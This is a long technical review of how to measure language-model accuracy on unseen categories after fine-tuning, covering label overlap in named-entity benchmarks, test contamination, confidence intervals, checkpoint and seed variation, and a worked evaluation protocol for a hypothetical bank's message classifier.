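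If *K* = 3 and the training data contain two mentions of a type with a similarity of 0.9 and one mention of a type with a similarity of 0.4, the numerator is 0.9 + 0.9/2 + 0.4/3 = 1.483 and the denominator is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.833. Familiarity is then about 0.81, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.73. A benchmark's score is the average over its types.

The metric gives the most weight to the closest mentions, so a few close matches raise the score quickly. With *K* = 1,000, the ten closest mentions account for 39% of the score and the closest hundred for 69%. Once the training data has a thousand mentions of a perfectly matching type, adding more doesn't change the score, although F1 in the paper's results kept rising with the number of mentions.

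| Training set | Source of labels | Familiarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | knowledge base | 0.563 | 0.287 |
| LitSet | knowledge base | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| NuNER | language model | 0.893 | 0.551 |
| PileNER | language model | 0.887 | 0.568 |
| AskNews | language model | 0.899 | 0.585 |

*Averages over the seven benchmarks.*

The sets with higher Familiarity gave much better models. But the two weakest sets are also the only two labelled from knowledge bases, and LitSet is known to leave many names unlabelled, so label quality may explain much of the gap. Within each training set, the correlation between a type's Familiarity and its F1 was between 0.30 and 0.52, so Familiarity accounts for roughly 9% to 27% of the variation in F1 between types.

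### Changing only the training types

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Golde and colleagues cut NuNER and PileNER into small subsets containing the types most similar to the test types, the least similar, or those in the middle. They ranked the types either by their highest similarity to any test type or by entropy, which is low if a type closely resembles one or a few test types and is about equally distant from the rest.

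| Training types, by similarity to test types | NuNER: Familiarity / F1 | PileNER: Familiarity / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy: most similar | 0.806 / 0.458 | 0.880 / 0.458 |
| Entropy: middle | 0.630 / 0.336 | 0.534 / 0.308 |
| Entropy: least similar | 0.530 / 0.280 | 0.596 / 0.333 |
| Highest similarity: most similar | 0.865 / 0.425 | 0.896 / 0.435 |
| Highest similarity: middle | 0.637 / 0.309 | 0.551 / 0.262 |
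| Highest similarity: least similar | 0.364 / 0.237 | 0.389 / 0.298 |

With NuNER, F1 fell from 0.458 to 0.280 when the training types were the least similar to the test types instead of the most similar. The architecture, the number of training steps and the test were the same, so this is good evidence that label overlap raises "zero-shot" scores considerably.

For PileNER, models trained on the least similar types scored higher than those trained on the middle ones under both rankings, probably because the subsets differed in size. The least similar subset contained 5% of all types, while the other two contained about 1% each. The NuNER comparison is fairer because its most and least similar subsets each contained 0.5% of the types. The paper mistakenly gives the fall for PileNER under the entropy ranking as 17.8 points, which is the difference between the NuNER scores in its table. The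 PileNER scores differ by 12.5 points.

A model trained only on the 0.5% of NuNER types least like anything in the test still reached an F1 of 0.237, the lowest score in the table. So a model keeps a good part of its ability to find new types without training on similar ones, at least on these benchmarks, where most of the types had appeared in the pretraining data of GLiNER's underlying network.

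### The same name with different rules

Familiarity compares the names of types, not what annotators marked. Golde and colleagues give the example of "artist" and "musician", which are close in meaning even if two datasets apply them to different people. Zamai and colleagues found a clearer case in "title", which means a title of nobility in one training set and the title of a film in a benchmark. Matching types by name would count the film title as a seen type.

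Such conflicts can affect even a type with thousands of training examples. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight language models on standard datasets and analysed the errors of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B. The most common error, 38% of the total, was to find the right words but give them the wrong type. For example, the model labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, whereas the dataset's rules put adjectives derived from place names under "miscellaneous". Familiar labels caused similar errors in GoLLIE.

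In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called CALON on 3.1 million examples from 84 sources and tested it on 15 entity benchmarks. They kept the test datasets out of training, but the name of every entity type in the 15 benchmarks appears in the training data. The paper acknowledges this and describes the benchmarks as tests of transfer to new domains and annotation rules, which also fairly describes most "zero-shot" tests in this field.

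Unlike Golde and colleagues, the CALON team found that F1 did not consistently rise with the number of training examples of a type. CALON's lead over its strongest competitor was largest on the rarest third of types. Repeated training on the same type names is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its high scores. But the tests included no unseen types, so the results don't show how much CALON's scores would drop on them.

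The names a model has to find can also overlap with the training data. *Padārtha* (2026), a collection of labelled Sanskrit texts, separates names that occur word for word in the training data from names that don't. It reports that all models found the first kind far more reliably, and that the gap was largest for models fine-tuned on the task. When a word had a different type from its usual one, the fine-tuned models gave the wrong type at least as often as the right one. They had partly memorized names instead of learning to use context.

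### Benchmarks with separate types

Zamai and colleagues tried to remove the overlap between training and test types. They merged PileNER types that differed only in spelling and removed nearly all the types that appeared in their test sets, keeping basic ones such as "person" and "location". The remaining 391 types included 7% of the types in the seven standard benchmarks. They trained their model, SLIMER, on only ten examples per type, half of which contained no name to find, and put written definitions in the prompt.

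They also tested it on BUSTER, a set of financial documents with types such as "buying company" and "selling company". By their count, none of the models had trained on any of these types.

| Model | Test types already in training | F1, seven standard benchmarks | F1, BUSTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNER-T5 | 95% | 0.691 | 0.279 |
| GLiNER-L | 95% | 0.609 | 0.266 |
| GoLLIE | 22% | 0.584 | 0.277 |
| SLIMER | 7% | 0.540 | 0.453 |

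*The second column refers to the standard benchmarks.*

SLIMER, the model with the least overlap, had the lowest score on the standard benchmarks and by far the highest on BUSTER. Label overlap can't fully explain the other models' sharp drop on BUSTER, because the dataset is difficult in other ways. Its documents are long, and GNER can process only 150 words at a time. Models also have to identify each company's role in a deal, although they were trained to label companies as organizations. SLIMER also benefited from definitions that ChatGPT wrote after reading three labelled examples of each type. Without definitions it scored 0.404, still higher than the other models.

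To compare the methods more fairly, Zamai and colleagues retrained GNER and GoLLIE on SLIMER's types, starting from the same base model as SLIMER. On the standard benchmarks, the Llama-based version of GNER fell from 0.661 to 0.482, and GoLLIE from 0.584 to 0.532. GoLLIE's prompts already contained definitions, which may be why it lost less. Both models also had much less training data than before, so these drops are upper limits on the effect of overlap.

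Cocchieri, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *ZERONER*, set stricter rules. They adapted three datasets, of general, biomedical and legal text, so that no type was shared between training, choosing the best version of the model, and testing. They reserved the rarest types for the last two. The 12 test types include "bacterium", "witness" and "work of art". A language model labelled the training text with types it generated itself. The team then removed every training type whose name matched or contained the name of a test type. To catch synonyms such as "location" and "place", they also removed every training type whose description was almost identical to that of a test type. Related types with somewhat different descriptions could still remain in the training data.

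Scores on these benchmarks are low:

| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| ZERONER, 0.1 billion weights | 0.39 |
| GLiNER-L, first version | 0.39 |
| GLiNER-L, version 2.1 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned for this task, with descriptions | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with type names only | 0.26 |
| SMXM | 0.19 |

Cocchieri and colleagues retrained SMXM, an older model, on the human-labelled part of each dataset, leaving out the test types. Its training examples came from the right field but covered only a few types, while ZERONER was trained on machine-labelled examples of 5,731 types from general text. ZERONER did much better, which suggests that training on many types helps a model with new types more than training on text from the same field does. This evidence is not conclusive, because the team couldn't reproduce SMXM's published scores.

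Cocchieri and colleagues found that nearly all the test types overlapped with the training data of both GLiNER models, but they counted any shared word as overlap. Only 5 of the 12 test types exactly matched a training type for the first version, and 9 did for version 2.1, yet version 2.1 did worse. The two versions were trained on labels from different language models, ChatGPT and Mistral, and the quality of those labels apparently mattered more than the number of matching names.

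Retrieval tests that keep training and test types separate give similarly modest results. In *NER Retriever* (2025), a system had to find every passage that mentions an entity of a given type, and none of the test types or documents had appeared in its training. It was scored by R-precision, which for a type with 50 correct passages is the share of the first 50 results that are correct. Even when it was given the location of the names in each passage, the system scored only between 0.34 and 0.37 on the three datasets.

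These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.6 or 0.7 that models reach on the standard benchmarks, because the texts and types differ. Reporting one model's scores at several levels of difficulty is clearer. *SLIMER-IT* (2024), an Italian version of SLIMER, has separate tests for familiar types in familiar text, familiar types in new kinds of text, and new types.

### When the model has already read the test

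A model has usually met the types left out of fine-tuning in pretraining, and this becomes a problem only if it has read the test itself. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, distinguish three forms of this contamination:

- *Guidelines.* The model has read the rules for a dataset's labels, which are often public even if the dataset isn't.
- *Raw text.* The model has read the test sentences without labels. Many datasets use Wikipedia, where the links already show where some of the names begin and end.
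- *Annotations.* The model has read the labelled examples.

A model may have read hundreds of labelled examples of a category before fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data contains none. ChatGPT, for instance, could reproduce parts of CoNLL-2003, the best-known dataset for named entities. A test on such a category is not zero-shot, even if the model read only the training part of the dataset. The comparison with other models trained on the same part may still be fair.

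Sometimes a published model has already been fine-tuned on labelled examples of the "unseen" categories, and other teams then reuse it. In the original InstructUIE paper, the model scored 0.210 on restaurant queries when that dataset was left out of training and 0.826 when it was included. The CALON paper later tested the released InstructUIE model on the same queries and reported 0.809, because the released version had been trained on that dataset. The CALON paper marks the score to show this, but a reader who took it for a zero-shot result would overestimate the model's zero-shot score almost fourfold.

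If the training data are public, researchers can search them, usually for identical strings. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counted a test example as possibly leaked if it shared 13 consecutive words with the pretraining text. Such a search misses the same content worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for programming problems equivalent to those in two benchmarks. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in one benchmark and for 76% of the problems in the other. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

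They then fine-tuned models on reworded versions of half of a reasoning benchmark, mixed into other data at about the rate they had found in real training data, 4 items in 10,000. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In heavier training, the gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, though one of the comparison tests was so hard that the model scored near chance throughout. The study didn't cover named entities. If the same holds there, a model that has read some labelled sentences from a benchmark could do better on the rest of it, including entity types that its fine-tuning left out, without doing better on text from other sources.

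For closed models, researchers can either prompt the model to reproduce the test or compare its results on older and newer datasets. According to *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023), a reproduced example is strong evidence that the model has seen the test, but a failure to reproduce one proves little. A comparison by date catches more cases but also gives false alarms, for example if newer datasets are harder. Li and Flanigan compared 12 models on 16 classification datasets. The models did better than always guessing the most common answer much more often on datasets published before the models' training data were collected. Those models are now very old, so their poor results on new datasets don't apply to current ones. A comparison by date can also miss contamination if a developer trains on a dataset's inputs before the dataset is published. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI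 did this with one of the newer datasets, which its creators had tried out on OpenAI's models before publishing it.

Contamination doesn't explain everything. Zhan and colleagues gave their eight models five examples in the prompt, and all of them did far worse than after fine-tuning, even on CoNLL-2003, so they did not remember enough of that dataset to solve it. The results were similar on a corrected version of the dataset, which is unlikely to be in pretraining data because users have to assemble it themselves. Replacing labels such as "person" with arbitrary letters during fine-tuning also made almost no difference. This test is less convincing because it covers only seen categories, and because thousands of examples can teach a model that B means "person", after which any memorised names would help as before.

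The bank is in a better position than most researchers because its customers' messages are private and probably not in any model's pretraining data. Its main risk is overlap in its own files. Staff must have filed bereavement messages somewhere before they had a label for them. If they used "account closure", the fine-tuning data may contain hundreds of bereavement messages that are now mislabeled.

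## What can go wrong in measuring accuracy on rare and unseen categories?

Even if the bank has removed all bereavement messages from its fine-tuning data, it can still badly misjudge how well its model handles them, depending on how it scores the test and how it chooses the model to test.

### Averages that hide the failures

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 customer messages, 980 are about the three seen topics and 20 are about the two unseen ones. The model gets 95% of the messages on seen topics right and 5% of those on unseen topics, with the same accuracy on every topic within each group.

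| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all messages | 93.2% |
| Average over the five topics | 59.0% |
| Harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy | 9.5% |

The first figure looks good only because unseen topics are 2% of the messages. The harmonic mean combines *S*, the average accuracy over seen categories, with *U*, the average over unseen ones:

$$H = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

The harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy, *H*, is close to zero if either accuracy is. *SDM-Net* (2019) lists an image classifier with 88.6% accuracy on seen categories and 0.4% on unseen ones, which gives an ordinary average of 44.5% but a harmonic mean of 0.8%. *Using Fictitious Class Representations to Boost Discriminative Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) explains that researchers average accuracy by category so that large categories don't dominate, and use the harmonic mean because they want a model to do well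 on both groups.

The bank may not want that. If it calibrated the model to reach 75% on seen topics and 60% on unseen ones, the harmonic mean would rise from 9.5% to 66.7%, but the model would misclassify 185 more messages in every 1,000. The harmonic mean also hides which group is doing badly, since accuracies of 80% and 20% give the same result as 32% and 32%. It is safer to report *S* and *U* separately, along with the accuracy expected at the real frequencies. If the calibration constant is adjustable, the seen-unseen curve shows all the available trade-offs.

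These measures don't show how often a message labelled "bereavement" is about a death. If the model wrongly gives an unseen label to 3% of the 980 messages on seen topics, it produces 29 false alarms, more than the 20 messages on unseen topics. A test should therefore also report precision, the share of the unseen labels assigned by the model that are correct.

### Which answers the model may give

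The bank's hypothetical model from the first section got 8 of 100 messages right when all five labels were allowed, and 90 right when only the two unseen labels were. In each of the 82 messages it got wrong only with all five labels, a seen label outranked the right one. This is the main way that fine-tuning on some categories causes mistakes on others, and a test that allows only the unseen labels can't detect it.

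A shorter list also makes guessing easier. An accuracy of 60% is only slightly above chance with two candidates, but far above chance with the 37 in the phone study. Papers should therefore report the number of candidates alongside both kinds of accuracy, and use the same list for every model they compare.

### Too few examples, or too few categories

For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* independent examples right, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error and the usual 95% interval:

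$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$$

At 40% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 21 points either way with 20 examples and about 4 with 500. With 20 bereavement messages, the bank couldn't tell a model that is right a quarter of the time from one that is right more than half the time.

The formula itself fails on small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The worst case is a score of zero, which is common for unseen categories. The standard error is then zero too, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026)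 also settles on Wilson for answers that are simply right or wrong. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

A model that gets none of 20 messages right could, by this formula, have a true accuracy of up to 16%, so we can't conclude from such a test that the model never predicts this category.

Comparing two models takes fewer test messages if both models answer the same ones, because some messages are hard for every model and that variation cancels out. Suppose two models score 40% and 45% on 500 messages. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 6.1 points, so it could be chance. If the models' results on individual messages have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's paired formula reduces the margin to 4.3 points.

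All these intervals assume that the examples are independent, which messages about the same topic usually aren't. If the model has learned to recognise bereavement, it will get most bereavement messages right, and the hundredth such message adds little evidence about other topics. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. With *m* messages per topic and a correlation of ρ between results on the same topic, it is

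$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the number of independent messages that would be equally informative. With an invented ρ of 0.2, three tests of 500 messages each compare as follows:

| Test | Design effect | Equivalent independent messages | Margin at 40% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 topics, 100 messages each | 20.8 | 24 | 20 points |
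| 50 topics, 10 messages each | 2.8 | 179 | 7 points |
| 500 topics, 1 message each | 1 | 500 | 4 points |

More messages on the same five topics would hardly help, because no number of them could give more information than 25 independent messages (5/0.2). The effect can be large in real tests. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard errors on one reading test.

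The bank can ignore the design effect if it only wants to know how its model handles bereavement and power of attorney, though it still needs many messages on those two topics. To claim that its method works on new topics, it needs to test the method on many topics. The phone study's roughly 10,500 tests on rare behaviours are strong evidence about those 21 behaviours but much weaker evidence about rare behaviours in general. The emotion study had only eight categories, and ZERONER's benchmarks had 12 test types.

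With so few categories, even the corrected formulas aren't reliable. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, below which the formulas tend to understate uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small grouped datasets, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave correct intervals. For larger tests, the software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups instead of single examples and corrects for multiple comparisons. The correction matters when a team reports each category separately, because without it, about one of 21 categories with no real change will look significant at the usual 5% level.

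### Choosing the model on the categories it is tested on

Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If a team keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on bereavement messages, the test on that category is no longer zero-shot, because the team used labelled bereavement messages to choose the model, even though it never trained the model on them.

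The winning checkpoint's score is also too high, because the checkpoint won partly by luck. If ten checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 40% and their errors on 100 messages were independent, the best would score about 47.5% on average. Real checkpoints from one run make similar errors, so the best score is inflated by less than this.

In 75 training runs on mathematics and commonsense questions, Chang, Zhang and Wu (*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions and compared it with the last checkpoint of the same run. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the questions used to pick it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. Even with separate validation data, choosing by accuracy gave no clear improvement over keeping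 the last checkpoint, and choosing by the lowest validation loss was worse by about 0.7 points. These tests covered familiar kinds of question, but they suggest that the bank would lose little by fixing the length of training in advance and keeping the last checkpoint.

The way settings are chosen can distort a comparison much more when the test data differ from the training data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained image classifiers on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on another. On one dataset of coloured digits, ordinary training scored 52.0% and a special method called invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% when they chose the settings on held-out training data. When they chose the settings on data from the test domain, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%. Invariant risk minimization's lead of nearly 12 points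 therefore came entirely from how they chose the settings. This dataset was an extreme case. Across all seven datasets, the same change raised the average for ordinary training by only about 2 points.

Choosing prompts for language models causes the same problem. According to *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), researchers had used many labelled examples to choose prompts but described their results as needing only a few. When prompts were chosen using only those few examples, they were barely better than random ones.

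A bank can tune a setting such as a calibration constant by treating some seen categories as unseen, a method called pseudo cross-validation. Chao and colleagues tuned their image classifiers in a similar way, and *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) did so to find the calibration constant that gave the highest harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy. The bank could instead weight the two accuracies by how often it expects messages of each kind.

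Stand-ins work only if they resemble the real unseen categories. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing the settings by leaving out one training domain at a time. On the coloured digits, ordinary training then reached only 34.2% accuracy, compared with 52.0% under the simpler selection method. On the other six datasets, accuracy fell by less than a point on average.

### The same training, run again

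Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. A number called the seed determines these choices, so repeating a run with a new seed shows how much the result depends on them.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the classification head. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested each run on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words although neither follows from the other. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66%. Researchers who fine-tuned BERT only once could therefore have reached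 very different conclusions about whether it understands word order, depending on the run, and they could not have detected this from its score on familiar examples.

BERT is an older model, and its randomly initialized head may have added to the variation. But *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports a similar split between good and bad runs for CLIP image models that differed only in the order of their training images.

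Larger language models vary too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training method that they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. Sampling error on their test was only about 3.4 points either way, so an interval based on test examples alone would have missed most of the uncertainty. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods with 90% probability, when runs have a standard deviation of σ, each method needs about this many seeds:

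$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The standard deviation between runs, σ, was estimated at 4.4 points. At that level, reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about four seeds per method, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about a hundred. The phone study averaged five runs, so if its runs varied as much, its 10-point gap would be credible but its 2-point differences would be indistinguishable from noise. The estimate of σ is very rough, though, because it comes from three runs, one of which went badly wrong.

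The variation depends heavily on the task and the method:

- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances that correspond to a standard deviation of 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 on another.
- In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), three runs of a tiny model scored between 0.698 and 0.712 with full fine-tuning, but between 0.276 and 0.386 with the smallest LoRA matrices. The order of the main methods stayed the same for every seed, so large differences can survive a lot of noise.
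- In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), adding training data seemed to help steadily at one seed, and one of the steps was statistically significant. With three new seeds, the average scores were flat.

### Does success on one test predict success on another?

Most studies of how models handle unfamiliar data use a single test set and treat a good score as a sign that the model has learned the task properly. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether this inference is justified.

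They used two families of open models, OPT with 2.7 to 30 billion weights and OLMo2 with 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 32, 64 or 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. The task was the same as McCoy and colleagues', with "yes" or "no" as the answer. They then tested every model on the other of these two datasets and on six more, three of them designed to defeat shortcuts. The table shows part of the results for the largest models, trained on 128 examples from SNLI:

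| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion weights | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion weights | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

*Averages over three runs. Guessing gives 50%.*

Which model appears to generalise better can depend on the test dataset. OPT did better than OLMo2 on SciTail, which comes from science exams. But on PAWS, which pairs sentences with similar wording, OPT did no better than guessing and OLMo2 was 20 points ahead.

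Scores on different tests can still rise together simply because a model gets better at the task overall. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured each model at many checkpoints. For each unfamiliar test *d*, they fitted a curve *f<sub>d</sub>* that predicts the score from the model's accuracy on the dataset it trained on, and took the difference between the actual and predicted scores at checkpoint *t*:

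$$e_{t,d} = s_{t,d} - f_d(s_{t,\text{trained}})$$

If a checkpoint scores 74% on SciTail where the curve predicts 70%, its difference is +4 points. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation of these differences across checkpoints. If it is positive, checkpoints that score higher than predicted on one test tend to do so on the other.

The correlations between tests followed no general pattern. The same two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not get stronger with model size. A model that did unexpectedly well on one unfamiliar test therefore did not reliably do so on others.

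Part of the inconsistency may be noise. Several models scored close to 50% on some tests, and differences between checkpoints that all perform at chance are meaningless. The analysis also compares checkpoints of the same model, so a better model may still do better on most tests. It covers a single task, and the team couldn't determine whether the models' pretraining data included the test sets.

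Training on few examples can also be unstable. OLMo2 with 32 billion weights, trained on 128 MNLI examples, averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a spread of 24.8 points over three runs. If that spread is a standard deviation, it could come from two runs near 96% and one near 53%. OPT's accuracy on unfamiliar tests also swung widely during training, so picking a checkpoint by its test score is especially risky. The team avoided this by choosing checkpoints on the dataset used for training.

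All these tests changed the source of the text but kept the same two possible answers. Results on unseen categories probably vary at least as much, since GoLLIE's F1 on unseen labels ranged from zero to about 0.75 between datasets. A good result on one set of held-out categories is therefore weak evidence about how a model will do on another.

### The comparisons a claim needs

A claim that fine-tuning on some categories helps with others has several rival explanations, and each needs its own comparison.

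| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The untuned model, with the same candidate list | The model could already do it after pretraining |
| Full-data training with every category weighted equally | The gain came from reducing the imbalance between categories |
| The same number of training steps for every model | One model simply trained for longer |
| Several random choices of held-out categories | The chosen categories were unusually easy or hard |
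| Several seeds | The run was lucky |

It is easy to forget to keep the number of training steps equal when comparing models. If the bank leaves out half of its examples and still makes three passes over the remaining data, the model takes half as many steps. Each step lowers the logits of the unseen labels, so the shorter training could by itself reduce the bias against them.

The comparison models also need careful tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained a modern network in the ordinary way, with well-chosen settings, and it beat every previously published result on four standard datasets. None of the eight special methods they tested beat it by more than a point on average.

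Choosing categories at random doesn't guarantee that the seen and unseen groups are equally hard, but a team can check by measuring how well people do on each. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) did this in *HellaSwag*, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text. Half of the test questions came from topics in the training data and half from randomly chosen topics left out of it. BERT-Large scored 49.7% on the seen topics and 45.0% on the unseen ones. People scored 95.6% and 95.7%, so the unseen topics were no harder for them, and the model's drop probably came from the missing training examples. The categories in this test were the subjects of the questions and never the answers, so a bias toward seen labels couldn't arise.

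Rotating the held-out categories is a stronger check. If each category is left out of some training runs and included in others, the model's accuracy on the same test messages can be compared with and without training examples from that category, so the category's difficulty cancels out.

### A protocol

For a bank with 50 topics, a sound experiment could look like this:

1. Check the training data for label overlap, then divide the topics at random into five groups of ten.
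2. Before training, fix the prompt, the candidate list, the number of steps and the main measure. Keep the last checkpoint of every run.
3. For each group, fine-tune on the other four with three seeds. Train a model on all 50 topics, equally weighted, with the same seeds and number of steps. This takes 18 runs in total, and more seeds if the expected effect is small.
4. Choose any calibration constant on seen topics that stand in for unseen ones, never on the group being tested.
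5. Test every model, and the untuned one, on the same 50 or so new messages per topic, with all 50 labels allowed. Then repeat the test with only the ten held-out labels.
6. Report seen and unseen accuracy averaged by topic, precision on unseen labels, and the expected accuracy at the real frequencies of the topics.
7. For each topic, calculate the difference between the models on the same messages. Base the interval on variation between topics, and report the spread between seeds separately.
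8. Repeat the test on messages from another source, such as a different branch or a later year.

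## What happens when the task changes as well as the category?

The bank's model learned to sort customer messages by topic. When the first message about a death arrives, the correct answer is new but the task is the same. Other things can change too once a model is in use:

| Change | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| New category | The first message about bereavement |
| New subject matter | The same labels, but for messages to the mortgage department |
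| New format | Transcripts of phone calls instead of written messages |
| New rule | "Lost card" now includes stolen cards |
| New task | Write a reply, or judge how urgent a message is |

Fine-tuning may help with one of these changes and hurt with another. Boglioni and colleagues found that a model's success on one unfamiliar test didn't reliably predict its success on others, even when the task stayed the same. Each kind of change therefore needs its own test.

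### New subjects and new inputs

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of Americans' answers to survey questions. If 54% of people call education spending a top priority, the model should give that answer a probability of 0.54. Jo measured the error by how far probability would have to move along the scale of answers to match the survey. On questions left out of training, the average error fell from 0.22 before fine-tuning to 0.13 afterwards.

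Jo then trained the model on one subject at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on seven others. The match with the survey improved in all but one combination. The largest gains came when the two subjects were related, for example when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions.

Some of this transfer may have little to do with the subjects. Dividing all the original model's logits by one constant, without retraining, reduced the error from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half the gain from fine-tuning. The original model probably put too much probability on a single answer, and training on any subject could have taught it to spread its probability more widely. Jo doesn't compare the cross-subject results with this correction.

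The effects on other tasks were mixed. After training on the survey, the model did worse on nearly all of the 15 general-knowledge subjects for which Jo shows results. A version trained on short answers from a game show did better on general knowledge, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. Jo sees this as a loss of creative ability. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to stop early because its training answers were only a few words long.

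*Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (Podstawski, 2026) kept the task the same and changed the inputs. Podstawski fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to estimate 12 properties of a graph, a set of points joined by lines, from a text that lists which points are connected. The models trained on graphs from two of three random generators and were tested on graphs from the third.

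| | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of graph | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97 |
| Unfamiliar kind of graph | 0.89–0.96 | 0.47–0.80 |

*Ranges over the three models, averaged over the 12 properties.*

Rank correlation measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 10, 20 and 30 get a perfect score. R² also penalises wrong values, and it fell much further. The models could therefore still rank graphs by density or clustering, but their estimates of the actual values were less reliable. They also ranked larger graphs fairly well. Models trained on graphs with 20 to 30 points had rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.85 on graphs with 140 to 150 points.

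These averages probably overstate the models' ability. Every prompt gave the number of points and lines, which is enough to calculate two of the 12 properties (density and the average number of lines per point), and some of the others tend to rise with density. R² on unfamiliar graphs fell as low as 0.06 when the prompt listed each line separately instead of grouping the lines by point. Each model was trained and tested on the same format, so these results don't show how changing the format between training and testing would affect performance.

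### New rules for cards and directions

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim about changed tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). They trained an 11-billion-weight Llama model on two tasks, then changed one rule in each.

In the card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through a city. It gave its moves as compass directions during training, but had to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Each task had a text version and a version with pictures.

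| Accuracy under the new rule | Start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

*For navigation, accuracy is the share of single steps that were right.*

Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy under the new rule in all four versions, and reinforcement learning raised it. The reinforcement learning runs began with a supervised stage, which Chu and colleagues found they needed to stabilize the model's output format. The comparison is therefore between continuing supervised training and switching to reinforcement learning.

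The collapse in navigation accuracy resembles the failures on unseen categories, since "left" was never a correct answer in training. A model that keeps answering "north" gets almost every step wrong under the new rule, even if it has computed the correct route.

### Prompts, worked solutions and training time

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their models learned the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but when they had to use numbers, letters or symbols instead, their success rate fell from 98% to zero.

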